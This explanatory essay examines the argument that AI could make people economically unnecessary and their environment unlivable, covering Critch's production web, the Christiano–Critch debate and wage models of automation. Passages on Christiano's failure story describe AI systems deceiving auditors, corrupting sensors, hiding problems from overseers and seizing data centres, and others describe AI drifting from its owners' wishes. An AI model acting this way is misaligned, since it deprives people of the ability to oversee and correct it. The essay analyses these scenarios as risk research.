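# Could AI Make People Economically Unnecessary and Their Environment Unlivable?

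## What is the argument?

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them. Several AI risk researchers have argued that this loss could end in catastrophe even if machines never revolt and no one intends to kill. In the worst version, AI takes over the work that gives people economic and political influence, automated firms ignore the damage they do to air, water, land and climate, and people no longer have the power to stop the damage.

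The argument is easier to assess when it stands as a series of steps:

1. AI systems and robots replace most human work, because they do it faster and at lower cost.
2. People lose economic leverage, since hardly anyone needs their work any more and, without wages, they have less to spend.
3. Automated firms increasingly produce for one another and less for people.
4. The side effects of that production destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and breathable air.
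5. People can no longer enforce a correction.

Economists can test the first three steps, but whether industry could ruin the air or the soil is a question for physics and ecology, and the last step is about politics. The argument depends heavily on that last step. Factories have polluted rivers before, and people sued them, passed laws against them or voted out the governments that protected them. Environmental damage becomes a catastrophe only if these responses no longer work, and the argument is that they stop working once the people who complain are no longer economically needed.

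### The terms

Economists call these side effects externalities, meaning costs or benefits of an activity that fall on others and that the price does not reflect. A driver pays for fuel and parking, but not for the harm the exhaust does to people who breathe it in. Since the trip costs the driver less than it costs everyone together, people drive more than they would if they also had to pay for that harm. The usual remedies, such as a fuel tax or an emission standard, come from someone outside the market with the power to impose them.

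The labour share is the part of national income paid for human work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, put it at around 60% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States, stable for over a century, and put consumer spending there at around 70% of GDP. The two figures shouldn't be added together, because the first describes who receives income and the second describes what output is used for. They describe an economy in which people do much of the producing and most of the buying, and their wages help pay for what they buy. If AI does the work instead, people lose those wages, and much of their buying stops unless owners or governments pass the money on.

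Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Cognitive work excludes bricklaying and much of nursing, so the argument also depends on robots. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks like weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work the machines could not do. The worry is that AGI would leave little such work.

Economic leverage is the influence people have because others need their work, spending, taxes or cooperation. People can have it without being well off. A train driver with no savings has a good deal of leverage during a strike, while someone who lives comfortably on a state allowance has less, because the allowance depends on the goodwill of whoever pays it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that people who lose economic leverage also lose political and social influence, and that this loss could be permanent because AI could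 do such a wide range of tasks.

### Where the argument comes from

Parts of the argument are older than the current generation of AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 described a slow existential disaster in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's potential or its core values. The economic core appears in a 2016 blog post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, *Ascended Economy?*, which imagines companies whose workers are robots and whose managers and shareholders are algorithms. These companies trade with one another until hardly any of the activity has to do with people. Alexander worried that nobody could regulate the externalities of such companies. But he did not expect the future to look like this, because he thought superintelligent AI would probably transform the world before anyone had time to build an economy around it.

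The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a different slow failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). In his scenario, AI gets better at hitting targets that are easy to measure, such as profits or the number of reported crimes, and human reasoning gradually loses its influence over where society is going. He called this "going out with a whimper". He also described a failure "with a bang", in which AI systems that seek influence cause a sudden breakdown.

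Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, makes pollution and depletion central to the argument. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) tells several versions of a story about a "production web", his term for automated companies that supply one another and need no human input. In each version, the web uses up or destroys resources that people need and machines do not, until people can no longer survive, and no single person or machine is the cause. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) places the story in a taxonomy that sorts large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them. In October 2024 Critch called the process "industrial dehumanization", meaning the removal of people from the economy as producers and consumers, ending in their extinction. His essay *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) contrasts a machine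 economy, the industries needed to build and maintain machines, with a human economy of industries like healthcare and farming that serve people but not machines.

The paper by Kulveit and colleagues followed in January 2025 and widened the subject beyond the economy to include culture and the state. They published a shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. In the same month, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) described a scenario in which nearly everyone dies as a side effect of industrial progress.

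*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) later criticized the gradual accounts for assuming, openly or not, that technical progress in AI continues without interruption. The criticism is fair. If progress stalled well short of AGI, machines would not replace most human work, and the later steps in the argument would lose their basis.

### How it differs from misuse and from a takeover

Research on extreme risks from AI has mostly dealt with two other dangers. One is deliberate misuse, such as using AI to mount a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon. The other is a sudden takeover by a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Such an AI might behave well for a time to deceive its makers, then act abruptly to gain a decisive advantage.

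Gradual disempowerment does not require a malicious user or an AI that turns against its owners. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper software makes an ordinary business decision, its competitors have to follow, and the software may do exactly as its owners ask. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, stresses that this could happen even if developers prevent AI systems from seeking power or scheming. Critch also says that obedient AI would not be enough to prevent his own version of the scenario, and adds that some of the people whom the AI obeys may not much mind if humanity disappears.

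In practice the routes overlap. In the comments on Critch's 2024 essay, a reader asked how industrial dehumanization could be what finally causes human extinction. In most of the reader's models of how people could die out within ten years, technology is already so advanced that its deliberate or accidental use would kill everyone before slow industrial change could. Critch agreed about the coming decade. His slow route takes longer, with the last deaths as late as 2050, and he counts a case under it only if no loss of control over AI came first. That definition keeps the routes separate, but it does not quite answer the reader, because someone still has to explain why such dangerous technology would go unused for years while industrial change slowly killed everyone.

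The phrase "without intent to kill" also needs care. Critch expects between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate the process knowingly. He calls their attitude successionism, which means accepting that machines will replace humanity and that humanity will go extinct. For that minority, he calls the process "effectively consensual". Critch and Tsimerman divide the possible killings of all or almost all people into unintentional ones and ones that begin with an intent to kill, held by states, institutions, individuals or AI. In their unintentional scenario, nobody sets out to exterminate humanity, but robots kill violent protesters "as pests". Most of the last people later starve because farming is no longer profitable.

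Critch and Russell draw a related distinction in their taxonomy. They file the production web under "diffusion of responsibility", where so many parties contribute to a harm that none of them is uniquely accountable. They use "willful indifference" for companies that knowingly let pollution or resource depletion happen as a side effect of making money. The environmental part of the argument could fit either category, since a river can die because a hundred firms each pollute it a little or because one firm knowingly does so.

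### Three endings

In the mildest outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people lose influence amid wealth. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, but people live on dividends, redistribution or a basic income, and the economy booms by the usual measures. People lose their say over what economic activity is for, and eventually nearly all of it might serve AI operations, such as vast computing facilities that run calculations with no use or meaning to people.

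Kulveit and colleagues think this would be a catastrophe even if everyone ate well, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends of its own choosing. 80,000 Hours is less sure, and grants that some versions could look like a utopia under benevolent management. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the permanent disempowerment of a numerous and prosperous humanity as an endpoint separate from extinction. It applies the term only when people have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic means of ever getting it back. A city that lets AI run its power grid, but could stop using it next year, does not meet that definition.

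The second possible ending is deprivation, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment. People struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. AI firms outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or the supply chains for food and medicine decay because customers have too little money to be worth serving. Some goods might stay abundant. Kulveit and colleagues mention virtual worlds full of AI characters, which cost little once AI thinking is cheap, so a person might have endless entertainment but too little food. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the same path as a flowchart, in which capable AI comes into widespread use, viable jobs are lost, and people cannot afford what they need to survive.

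The last ending is extinction, which Critch expects to come through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all of these. He thinks humanity will more likely than not die out one way or another. Kulveit and colleagues also call extinction plausible, because human flourishing takes a large share of the world's resources, but their argument does not depend on it.

A society need not go through these endings in order. It could stay rich and powerless indefinitely if the arrangements that feed its people last after those people lose the power to defend them.

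### Two claims that can come apart

The argument contains two claims, that AI will make people economically unnecessary and that automated industry will ruin the environment they need to live. Either can be true without the other. People might lose their economic bargaining power even if the planet stays clean. Industry might also poison the planet while everyone still has a job. That would be a worse form of a familiar environmental crisis, and people could still use strikes, boycotts and taxes to fight it.

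Displacement and externalities are easy to confuse because both can leave people hungry. In the scenario by Critch and Tsimerman, landowners cover fields with solar panels because they earn more from powering machines than from farming. In this case of displacement, the land goes to the highest bidder at its market price, and people go hungry because they cannot match the bid. This involves no externality in the economist's sense, and the soil under the panels may be healthy. In some regions of the same scenario, pollution rises to levels that are toxic to people but harmless to machines. That is an externality, and it would harm people however much money they had for food.

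Kulveit and colleagues focus mainly on displacement. In their account, people are harmed through prices, neglected supply chains and states that no longer depend on their citizens, while poisoned air or water plays little part. Critch connects displacement to environmental harm. He and Russell compare automated industry to an algal bloom, which lives on sunlight and material from the sea and sometimes releases toxins that harm other sea life and human swimmers. The bloom gets nothing from the swimmers, so their illness doesn't slow it. Critch and Russell argue that a closed loop of automated companies would likewise have no incentive, from either production or consumption, to protect human well-being.

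The joint version therefore needs more to go wrong. Machines have to displace people, the remaining industry has to be destructive enough to make the Earth unlivable, and the displaced people have to be unable to stop it. Good evidence that wages will hold up would count against displacement but would have no bearing on how much pollution the biosphere can take. Similarly, a reader could accept everything Kulveit and colleagues write about displacement without yet having a reason to expect the air to become unbreathable.

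## How could an economy come to run without people?

For machines to displace people completely, some group of companies would have to operate without human workers or human customers. Critch's story, published on 31 March 2021, describes how that might happen.

### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* tells a story in which researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology companies use it to sell "management assistants". The software reads a company's cash flows, workflows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff and even settle quarrels without them. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and replaces some chief executives as well.

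After that, automated companies increasingly trade with each other, because they can negotiate and close a deal faster than a company where somebody has to read the contract. At first they work in materials, real estate, construction and utilities. They are joined by a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything if it has the right materials, a site, a few 3D printers and electricity. When Critch retold the story two years later with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, they added freight and logistics. Together these companies can supply everything each one needs. The builder puts up a power station, the power station supplies electricity to the materials plant, and the manufacturer turns the materials into robots for the builder.

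Meanwhile, one company develops an assistant that can do software engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages. At this stage nobody goes hungry, and the companies sell people abundant goods at very low prices. In the 2023 version, average quality of life rises in almost every country.

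The low prices make the companies hard to challenge in court. Critch notes that antitrust policy is based on consumer welfare, and it is hard to show that consumers suffer when everything gets cheaper. The companies also stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and pay each other in digital currencies, so auditors have no paper trail to follow. Even board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. Farmland, water and oxygen are destroyed only after this point.

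### What stays the same between versions

Critch then changes who does what, and in which order.

| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that software takes over first | Management | Engineering | Management |
| Work that it takes over next | Engineering | Management | Engineering |
| Banks | Companies stop using them | Same as 1a | Some banks automate and keep up |
| Governments | Lose track of the companies | Same as 1a | Demand regular reports on spending and aims |
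| Ending | People die out | People die out | People die out |

In version 1c, governments do respond, but some countries adopt looser rules to attract the automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries relax their own rules or lose importance. By the time some people ask for a shutdown, governments would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

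Critch calls the constant part a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that tends to play out no matter who carries out the steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one of them gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who walks in front. Competition keeps the automated companies on course, since a company that holds back loses business to one that doesn't.

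If Critch is right, fixing or closing one company would achieve little. He says it can be easier to talk a whole group out of going to a restaurant than to stop one member from going. He would therefore look for ways to reduce competitive pressure on all the companies together. He doesn't think every such process is bad. Regulators competing to find better safety rules, for example, could protect people.

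The versions illustrate this idea but can't confirm it, because Critch chose how each of them ends. Robustness depends on what happens when somebody interferes, and the only serious interference comes in version 1c, where Critch has the strict governments lose. Such governments might not lose, because mines and power stations can't move abroad the way money can, so a government has more hold over a production web than over most software companies.

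Critch and Russell give one real example of automated systems causing a harm that no single company chose. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes. People then stepped in and reversed the damage, so the example doesn't support the claim that people can't stop such harms.

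### Four steps to a closed loop

Critch and Russell analyse the 2023 version in four steps:

1. AI spreads at a time when it helps the people who use it.
2. People gradually hand over control, because institutions compete to work faster through automation and to close deals faster by choosing automated partners.
3. People can't agree on when, or by how much, to slow down or stop.
4. Once the companies form a closed loop, neither production nor consumption gives them a reason to protect human well-being, and eventually they do harm.

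The preference for fast partners is the most distinctive part of the story, but probably not the most important. A share trader may gain from an answer that comes a millisecond sooner, but someone buying steel for a bridge can wait a day for a better price. Companies that keep their human staff are also more expensive in the story, so they would lose customers even if nobody minded waiting. Cost alone could leave companies without workers, and speed would mostly affect how soon that happened.

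The last step is incomplete because a company that needs no human workers or customers may still have human shareholders, who expect a return on their investment.

### Who would get the profits?

Christiano pressed this point in the comments under Critch's 2021 post, which had loosely described each company's objective as "maximizing production". He asked why a company would have that objective if its AI were aligned with its shareholders, meaning that the AI did what they wanted. A company with aligned AI would also automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. But the proceeds would go towards things its shareholders want, including food and oxygen if those were running out.

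Critch and Russell later reworded the objective as a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status, which the software learns by imitating human business leaders. This seems closer to a real company's objective, but it doesn't answer Christiano's objection, because a profitable company still has profits to hand out.

Critch replied at the time that alignment comes in degrees and that treating a number close to 1 as if it were 1 is unsafe, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This arithmetic describes alignment only if small errors build up and nobody corrects them. Critch had an explanation for why nobody would. He imagined an automated chief executive that at first meets regularly with its board, which corrects it. The meetings make the company sluggish, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will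 match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement. Critch mentioned antitrust law as one obstacle.

Christiano thought this simply described a misaligned system. An AI that keeps its owners content from day to day while moving further from what they want has exactly the fault that alignment researchers try to prevent. He thought the story was dangerous only to the extent that its machines have that fault. Another commenter asked why the automated executives, who would see the trouble coming, wouldn't negotiate the missing agreement themselves, a good question that Critch doesn't answer in his account of the boards.

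The two also disagreed about how much of a competitive disadvantage it is to spend money on people. Critch expected companies that aim only to acquire more resources to beat companies that also care about something else. Christiano considered the effect tiny. He imagined that owners reinvest 99% of their income on average, while one group reinvests 95% and spends the rest. He estimated that the group's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. The loss may be even smaller, because if wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, the group's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900, and its share falls by roughly 31%.

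But Christiano's example assumes people who reinvest almost everything, and he put the actual global savings rate at about 25%. By the same rule, the wealth of people who reinvest 25% would grow only tenfold while that of rivals who reinvest everything grew 10,000-fold, leaving people richer but with almost no share of the economy's wealth. This is a fairly simple way for people to lose relative power, though taxes on the owners whose wealth grows fastest could slow or prevent it. It would lead to starvation only if the rivals also bid up the price of food and land faster than people's wealth grows.

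Critch granted that supporting people would cost little in the long run. He thought the danger was that bargaining would fail. In his summary, the web as a whole is misaligned with human culture, but each part serves the people it deals with well enough that they let it continue. So the two differed partly over how bad a system would have to be before its owners switched it off.

A third commenter challenged the objection in a way Critch had not. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where one of its shareholders lives. An AI that faithfully maximises the share price would then enrich and injure the same person. Christiano could reply that a properly aligned AI would consider everything the shareholder cares about, including her health, but it would still have no instruction to consider her neighbours, who own no shares.

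### Christiano's own story

Critch's post reminded Christiano of a similar story he had written but not published, and he posted it a week later as *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). In it, AI runs factories, warehouses, shipping and construction, and before long the automated factories mostly make components for other automated factories. People can no longer follow what the machines are doing, so they judge them by results, such as whether shareholders get paid and products sell.

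Some early failures are easy to fix. An AI adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones corrupt communications to make everything look fine while they let the enemy take a city. Each time, people add more sensors and penalise the AI when they discover a deception. Over the years, this trains the machines to prevent any problem from being reported, while other machines build and maintain the sensors. Eventually the machines seize the data centres, replace the incoming data with images that show everything going perfectly, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

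People in this story die because the machines are misaligned, not because of the production web it contains. Christiano confirmed the misalignment in the discussion that followed. Competition keeps people from stopping in time, since the United States can't halt its factories alone without falling behind China militarily. The story ends with an AI takeover, so it belongs with the sudden dangers even though the world drifts towards that takeover for years.

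Christiano wrote this scenario as a case where alignment turns out harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently than he expected, and the result is worse anyway. It was not his main forecast. His account is more complete than Critch's on the point they argued about, because it explains why the owners stop benefiting. It also requires a stronger assumption about the machines.

### Owners who don't mind

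By 2024 Critch had another explanation for why the owners might not prevent the outcome: some wouldn't want to. *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* sorts industries by whether machines need them. The machine economy consists of mining, materials, real estate, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy includes health care, agriculture, education, entertainment and environmental stewardship.

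At present these two economies depend on each other. A hospital needs electricity and a building, and a mine needs farms and hospitals because miners eat and fall ill. If robots replaced the miners, the mine could carry on after every farm had closed, but the hospital would still need electricity. This is why Critch worries about the human economy shrinking and wants to strengthen industries such as health care. Mining and construction still serve people today. Builders put up houses as well as data centres, and they would keep building houses as long as someone paid for them.

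Critch expects successionists to help shift the economy towards machines. He has met people who would sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future, in which technology takes life beyond its human form, and others who see AI systems as humanity's children. He writes that some people think humanity has done too much harm to deserve to survive. He also suspects that many people will find something beautiful or appealing in the idea of sacrificing humanity for an AI partner they love. Successionists could work on the same projects without agreeing with one another or even disclosing their reasons.

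He thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel okay with causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. He bases this estimate on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, not on a survey. People who discuss extinction with a researcher known for working on it are not a random sample of the profession, and someone who says that AI should replace humanity may never act on that view. This estimate is separate from his forecast for the general public, mentioned earlier, which has the same range.

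Some of Critch's examples fit poorly with the definition of a successionist as someone who foresees human extinction and accepts it. His list of attitudes that lead to successionism includes the selfishness of tobacco companies and the shortsightedness of oil executives who ignore global warming. But an oil executive who never thinks about the year 2100 hasn't accepted extinction. Such indifference is much more common than a belief that machines deserve to inherit the Earth, and it is easier to document. If indifference is enough for Critch's argument, his estimate about AI developers is unnecessary.

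### Robots as legal persons

Critch and Tsimerman deal with the owners in a different way. In their unintentional scenario, many of the robots end up with no owner.

The scenario starts in 2026 with language models handling business correspondence. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, until they make up perhaps 2% of the humanoid figures in big cities. They are patient and good at keeping secrets, and many people come to regard them as friends. By 2028 or 2029, people widely debate whether the robots are sentient. The robots join in, since many of them have been trained or asked to argue for their own rights. More and more jurisdictions grant some robots rights equal to people's, and some jurisdictions ban owning sufficiently intelligent robots, on the grounds that it is slavery.

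AIs also enter politics, first by advising politicians who promise to follow their advice and later, in some countries, as elected officials. In 2030 unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons, pledging to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators and supporters. They soon do almost all remaining paid work and become the main producers and consumers, while people become a minority of voters. These changes lead to the loss of farmland and to hunger.

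This gets around Christiano's objection, because a robot that owns its earnings has no shareholders to satisfy. But legislators would have to give machines property rights and, in enough places, the vote, and voters would have to let them do it while people were still the majority. The pledge to charity is also odd, because if the robots really gave their earnings away, and any sizeable part of the money went to charities for people, then people could buy food. Critch and Tsimerman don't explain why the money doesn't reach them.

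### What the story needs

Competition can push companies to replace their workers and deal mainly with other automated companies, and it can keep them from agreeing to slow down. But competition alone wouldn't stop the proceeds from reaching the people who own the companies. For that to happen, the AI would have to stop doing what its owners want, or machines would have to become owners themselves.

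In another version, the proceeds go to the owners and everyone else suffers. This requires only faithful AI and shareholders who care little about strangers. It is the most believable version because it requires no technology beyond the automation itself and no unusual beliefs. It probably wouldn't kill everyone, though, because the owners breathe the same air. Filters and greenhouses might protect them for a time, but they would have a strong reason to stop the damage before it reached them. Indifferent owners could cause mass deprivation, but extinction would require misaligned machines, real successionists in control, or a failure to cooperate so complete that the owners couldn't save even themselves.

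### Could machines keep the loop going?

All of these versions also need robots that can do the physical work. Machines would have to mine and refine ore, build factories and make more machines, including every chip and motor. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, humanoid robots can do almost any human job by 2027, and by 2029 privately owned fleets mine and manufacture enough to keep producing more robots.

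The International Federation of Robotics, in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), reported that a record 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate the number doubles about every eight years. In the fastest version of Critch's story, in which the whole process takes little more than a year, each automated factory gives rise to five more every day.

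The growth is very uneven. China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total, against 38,400 in the United States, according to ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026). Installations in the European Union fell by 11%, as Popa (2026) reported in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*. If a closed loop formed, it might well start inside one country, where a single government would have authority over most of it. The federation expects annual installations worldwide to rise from just over 600,000 in 2025 to 806,000 in 2029. This is healthy growth for an industry that sells machines to human customers, but it does not resemble the growth of a machine population that reproduces itself.

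Most of these robots repeat a narrow task, such as welding or lifting, that people have set up for them. The scenarios depend on machines that can also do irregular work, such as finding out why a pump has failed and crawling behind it to fix it. Humanoid robots are one attempt at this, but they are still rare. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile*, a Romanian report on the federation's figures, says only about 7,000 were sold for industrial and professional use in 2025. Buyers wanted many of them to generate AI training data rather than to do a job, and carmakers that test humanoids typically use fewer than ten.

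In a city of 10 million people, Critch and Tsimerman's 2% would mean about 200,000 robots, nearly thirty times the number sold worldwide in 2025. DCNews reports that Bank of America expects deliveries of 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. The 2030 figure would be enough for only about six such cities. Critch and Tsimerman's dates for robots therefore look several years too early, unless production grows much faster than the bank expects. A later date would give people more time to respond, but it wouldn't refute the scenario.

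An economy without people would also have to automate more than its factories. Some large mines already use driverless trucks, but people still maintain them, and a mine needs much more than trucks. Chips may be the hardest part to automate. Making an advanced chip takes extremely precise machines and very pure chemicals from specialised suppliers in several countries, which have suppliers of their own. A robot fleet that could do everything except make chips would shrink as its old chips failed. Better AI might help design the missing machines, but people or other machines would still have to build them and get them to work.

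A loop that is 99% automated still depends on the people who do the last 1%. This dependence protects humanity from the most extreme version of the production web, in which the companies need no human input. It protects most individuals less, because the people still needed would be a few thousand chip engineers and repair crews, whom the companies could pay very well. Everyone else might lose their economic leverage long before the loop was fully automated.

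## Would automation leave human labour with little value?

Employers might pay the last few chip engineers very well, but everyone else's pay would depend on how cheaply machines could do their work. Machines have been taking over human work for more than two centuries, and wages have risen anyway, so anyone who argues that AI would leave human labour with little value has to explain why the result would be different this time.

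### Why wages have risen so far

Economists often describe production as a set of tasks. A firm gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever costs less. Suppose a bakery buys a machine that kneads dough. The people who kneaded by hand lose that work, a loss economists call the displacement effect. But bread now costs less to make, so the bakery sells more of it and needs more people to decorate cakes and serve customers. This productivity effect raises demand for every task the machine can't do.

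Technology also creates new tasks that give people work, which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call the reinstatement effect in *Automation and New Tasks*. They concluded from US industry data that this effect had weakened over the previous three decades while displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing. In an earlier draft, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) found that automation in their model always lowers the labour share and may also lower wages, even when productivity rises.

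Over the long run, though, wages have risen. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) points out that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. He adds that people now do a much wider variety of work than when nearly everyone farmed.

A falling labour share can even help workers. If they get 60% of an output of 100, they earn 60. If automation then cuts their share to 55% but raises output to 120, they earn 66. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, and that further automation should raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied.

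These gains depend on machines being unable to do some of the work. The bakery hires more people to serve customers only because its machine can't serve them. If it could, the owner would respond to higher sales by buying more machines. New tasks wouldn't help workers if machines could do them from the start. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a post about a talk by the economist Anton Korinek, reports his view that no economic law requires technology to create jobs, and that it did so in a period when people were the bottleneck.

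### Wages can rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, modelled what happens to wages as machines come close to doing every human task. They divide jobs into small tasks. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' facial expressions. They rank these tasks by how much computing a machine needs for each, and assume that machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. New jobs don't protect workers from automation in this model because they only recombine old tasks. Prompt engineering, for example, combines writing, reading and evaluating.

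The tasks also depend on one another, so doing a lot of one can't easily make up for doing too little of another. People can do all of them. On any task below the line, one unit of machinery does as much as one worker. If K is the amount of machinery and L the number of workers, labour stays scarce as long as

share of tasks that machines can do < K / (K + L).

Below this limit, there are more machines per automated task than workers per human task, so an extra worker is worth more than an extra machine. Above it, so few tasks are left to people alone that some must work on the same tasks as machines. Firms can then swap workers for machines, so the wage falls to what a machine earns.

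With one unit of machinery per worker, the limit is half of tasks. In Korinek and Suh's example of this case, their formula implies that the wage rises by about 46% to a peak when machines can do roughly 30% of tasks, then returns to its starting level at 50%. Their other example has ten units of machinery per worker and tasks that depend more strongly on one another. In that example, the wage rises to nearly seven times its starting level, then falls by about 85% as the share of automatable tasks goes from 83% to 91%.

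Workers in that second economy would earn close to their highest wages ever just before the collapse. Autor and Kausik's result is therefore compatible with wages falling later, since it describes what more automation would do at today's level of machinery and labour.

Investment can delay the collapse because more machinery raises the limit. Whether it can prevent the collapse depends on whether there is a hardest human task. If there is, as the finite computing power of the brain suggests, machines will eventually be able to do it, and wages will collapse however much people invest. If there isn't, people will always have some tasks left, and wages can grow forever as long as automation is slow enough for investment to keep up. With the paper's illustrative numbers, automation is slow enough if machines take over no more than about 18% of the remaining tasks each year.

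Korinek and Suh simulated four cases:

| Scenario | Work left for people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrinks by 1% a year but never runs out | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the last task goes |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Falls quickly, then a long tail of hard tasks remains | Collapse, then recover from around year 9 |

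Korinek and Suh assumed these dates, which they took from a 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The order of events is more informative than the dates. In both AGI scenarios, wages collapse while some tasks still require people, so those tasks do not guarantee good pay.

In the model, wages collapse to the level they had before machines did any tasks, not to zero. If AI also speeds up research, wages may even start growing again, including for workers whom machines can completely replace, because better technology makes both people and machines more productive.

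### The cost of replacing a worker

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale who also worked on the task model, derives a limit on wages from the price of computing. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AGI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. An employer who hires a person saves the computing that a machine would have used. In the long run, therefore, nobody can earn more than

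price of a unit of computing × units needed to replace the worker.

Restrepo separates essential work that growth depends on, such as producing energy, from supplementary work that growth can do without, such as crafts or hospitality. Machines eventually do every kind of essential work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but it pays less than the ceiling because employers would automate it if it paid more.

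Meanwhile the labour share falls to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers perform about 10^21, which equals only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But he also cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10^54 operations per second, which would make the brainpower of eight billion people negligible by comparison.

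A small share of a large economy can still be a decent income. If the economy grew tenfold while the labour share fell from 60% to 6%, workers would earn the same total as before. But they would probably have less economic leverage, because a strike would stop much less of the economy.

Whether people could live on their wages depends on how the cost of machine work compares with the cost of food. Suppose a machine does an hour of human work for $0.50. An employer who cares only about the result won't pay a person more than that. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year then earns at most $1,000. Food at $3 a day costs $1,095 a year, so this person can't afford enough food, let alone rent.

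In this example, the wage would cover food if food were only 9% cheaper, and machines that farm could well make it cheaper. Restrepo has a more general reason to doubt that wages would fall this far. He argues that total wages can't drop below their level in an economy with no computing power. If they did, a group of workers could leave, produce things for one another in the old way and be better off. For example, workers wouldn't accept $0.50 an hour if they could produce more than that by farming with their neighbours.

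But Restrepo's floor for wages is lower than it may sound. Wages today already benefit from machines that do part of the work, so they could fall a long way before reaching the level of an economy without computers. He also shows that the path of wages depends on what slows automation. If it is a shortage of computing power, total wages rise throughout the transition. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for AI to learn each task, workers lose pay suddenly when it learns the last task they are trained for.

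Workers who leave the AI economy also need somewhere to farm. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument breaks down if production needs finite resources as well as work, because these workers would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Wages can therefore fall below the cost of food only if such a resource, for example land or energy, is in short supply.

### Does comparative advantage protect wages?

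Smith thinks people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. His argument rests on comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do the work that requires giving up the least. He gives the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still employs the secretary, because every hour the venture capitalist spends typing is an hour he can't spend making deals.

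In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which he reposted in 2026 with clarifications, Smith applies the idea to medicine. In his example, a doctor's appointment produces $1,000 of value with an AI doctor and $200 with a human one. The computing used for the AI appointment would produce $2,000 if it were used for electrical engineering instead. It therefore makes sense to use the AI for engineering and have the human doctor see the patient, even though the AI is five times better at medicine.

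The machine that costs $0.50 an hour to run would be much less of a threat if machines were this scarce. If it could earn $20 an hour elsewhere, its owner would charge $20, and a person could earn up to $40,000 a year for the same 2,000 hours. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* argues similarly that people are short of time while AI is short of computing power, and that this difference keeps people in work.

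Matthew Barnett replies that software, unlike the venture capitalist, can be copied. His article *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published in January 2025 by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, argues that AGI could multiply at least as fast as factories can produce the hardware it runs on. As long as a machine earns $20 an hour and costs far less to build and run, investors will build more of them, and competition between owners will lower the price of the machines' work. Barnett adds that comparative advantage shows only that people gain from trade, and that they could gain from it and still earn too little to buy food.

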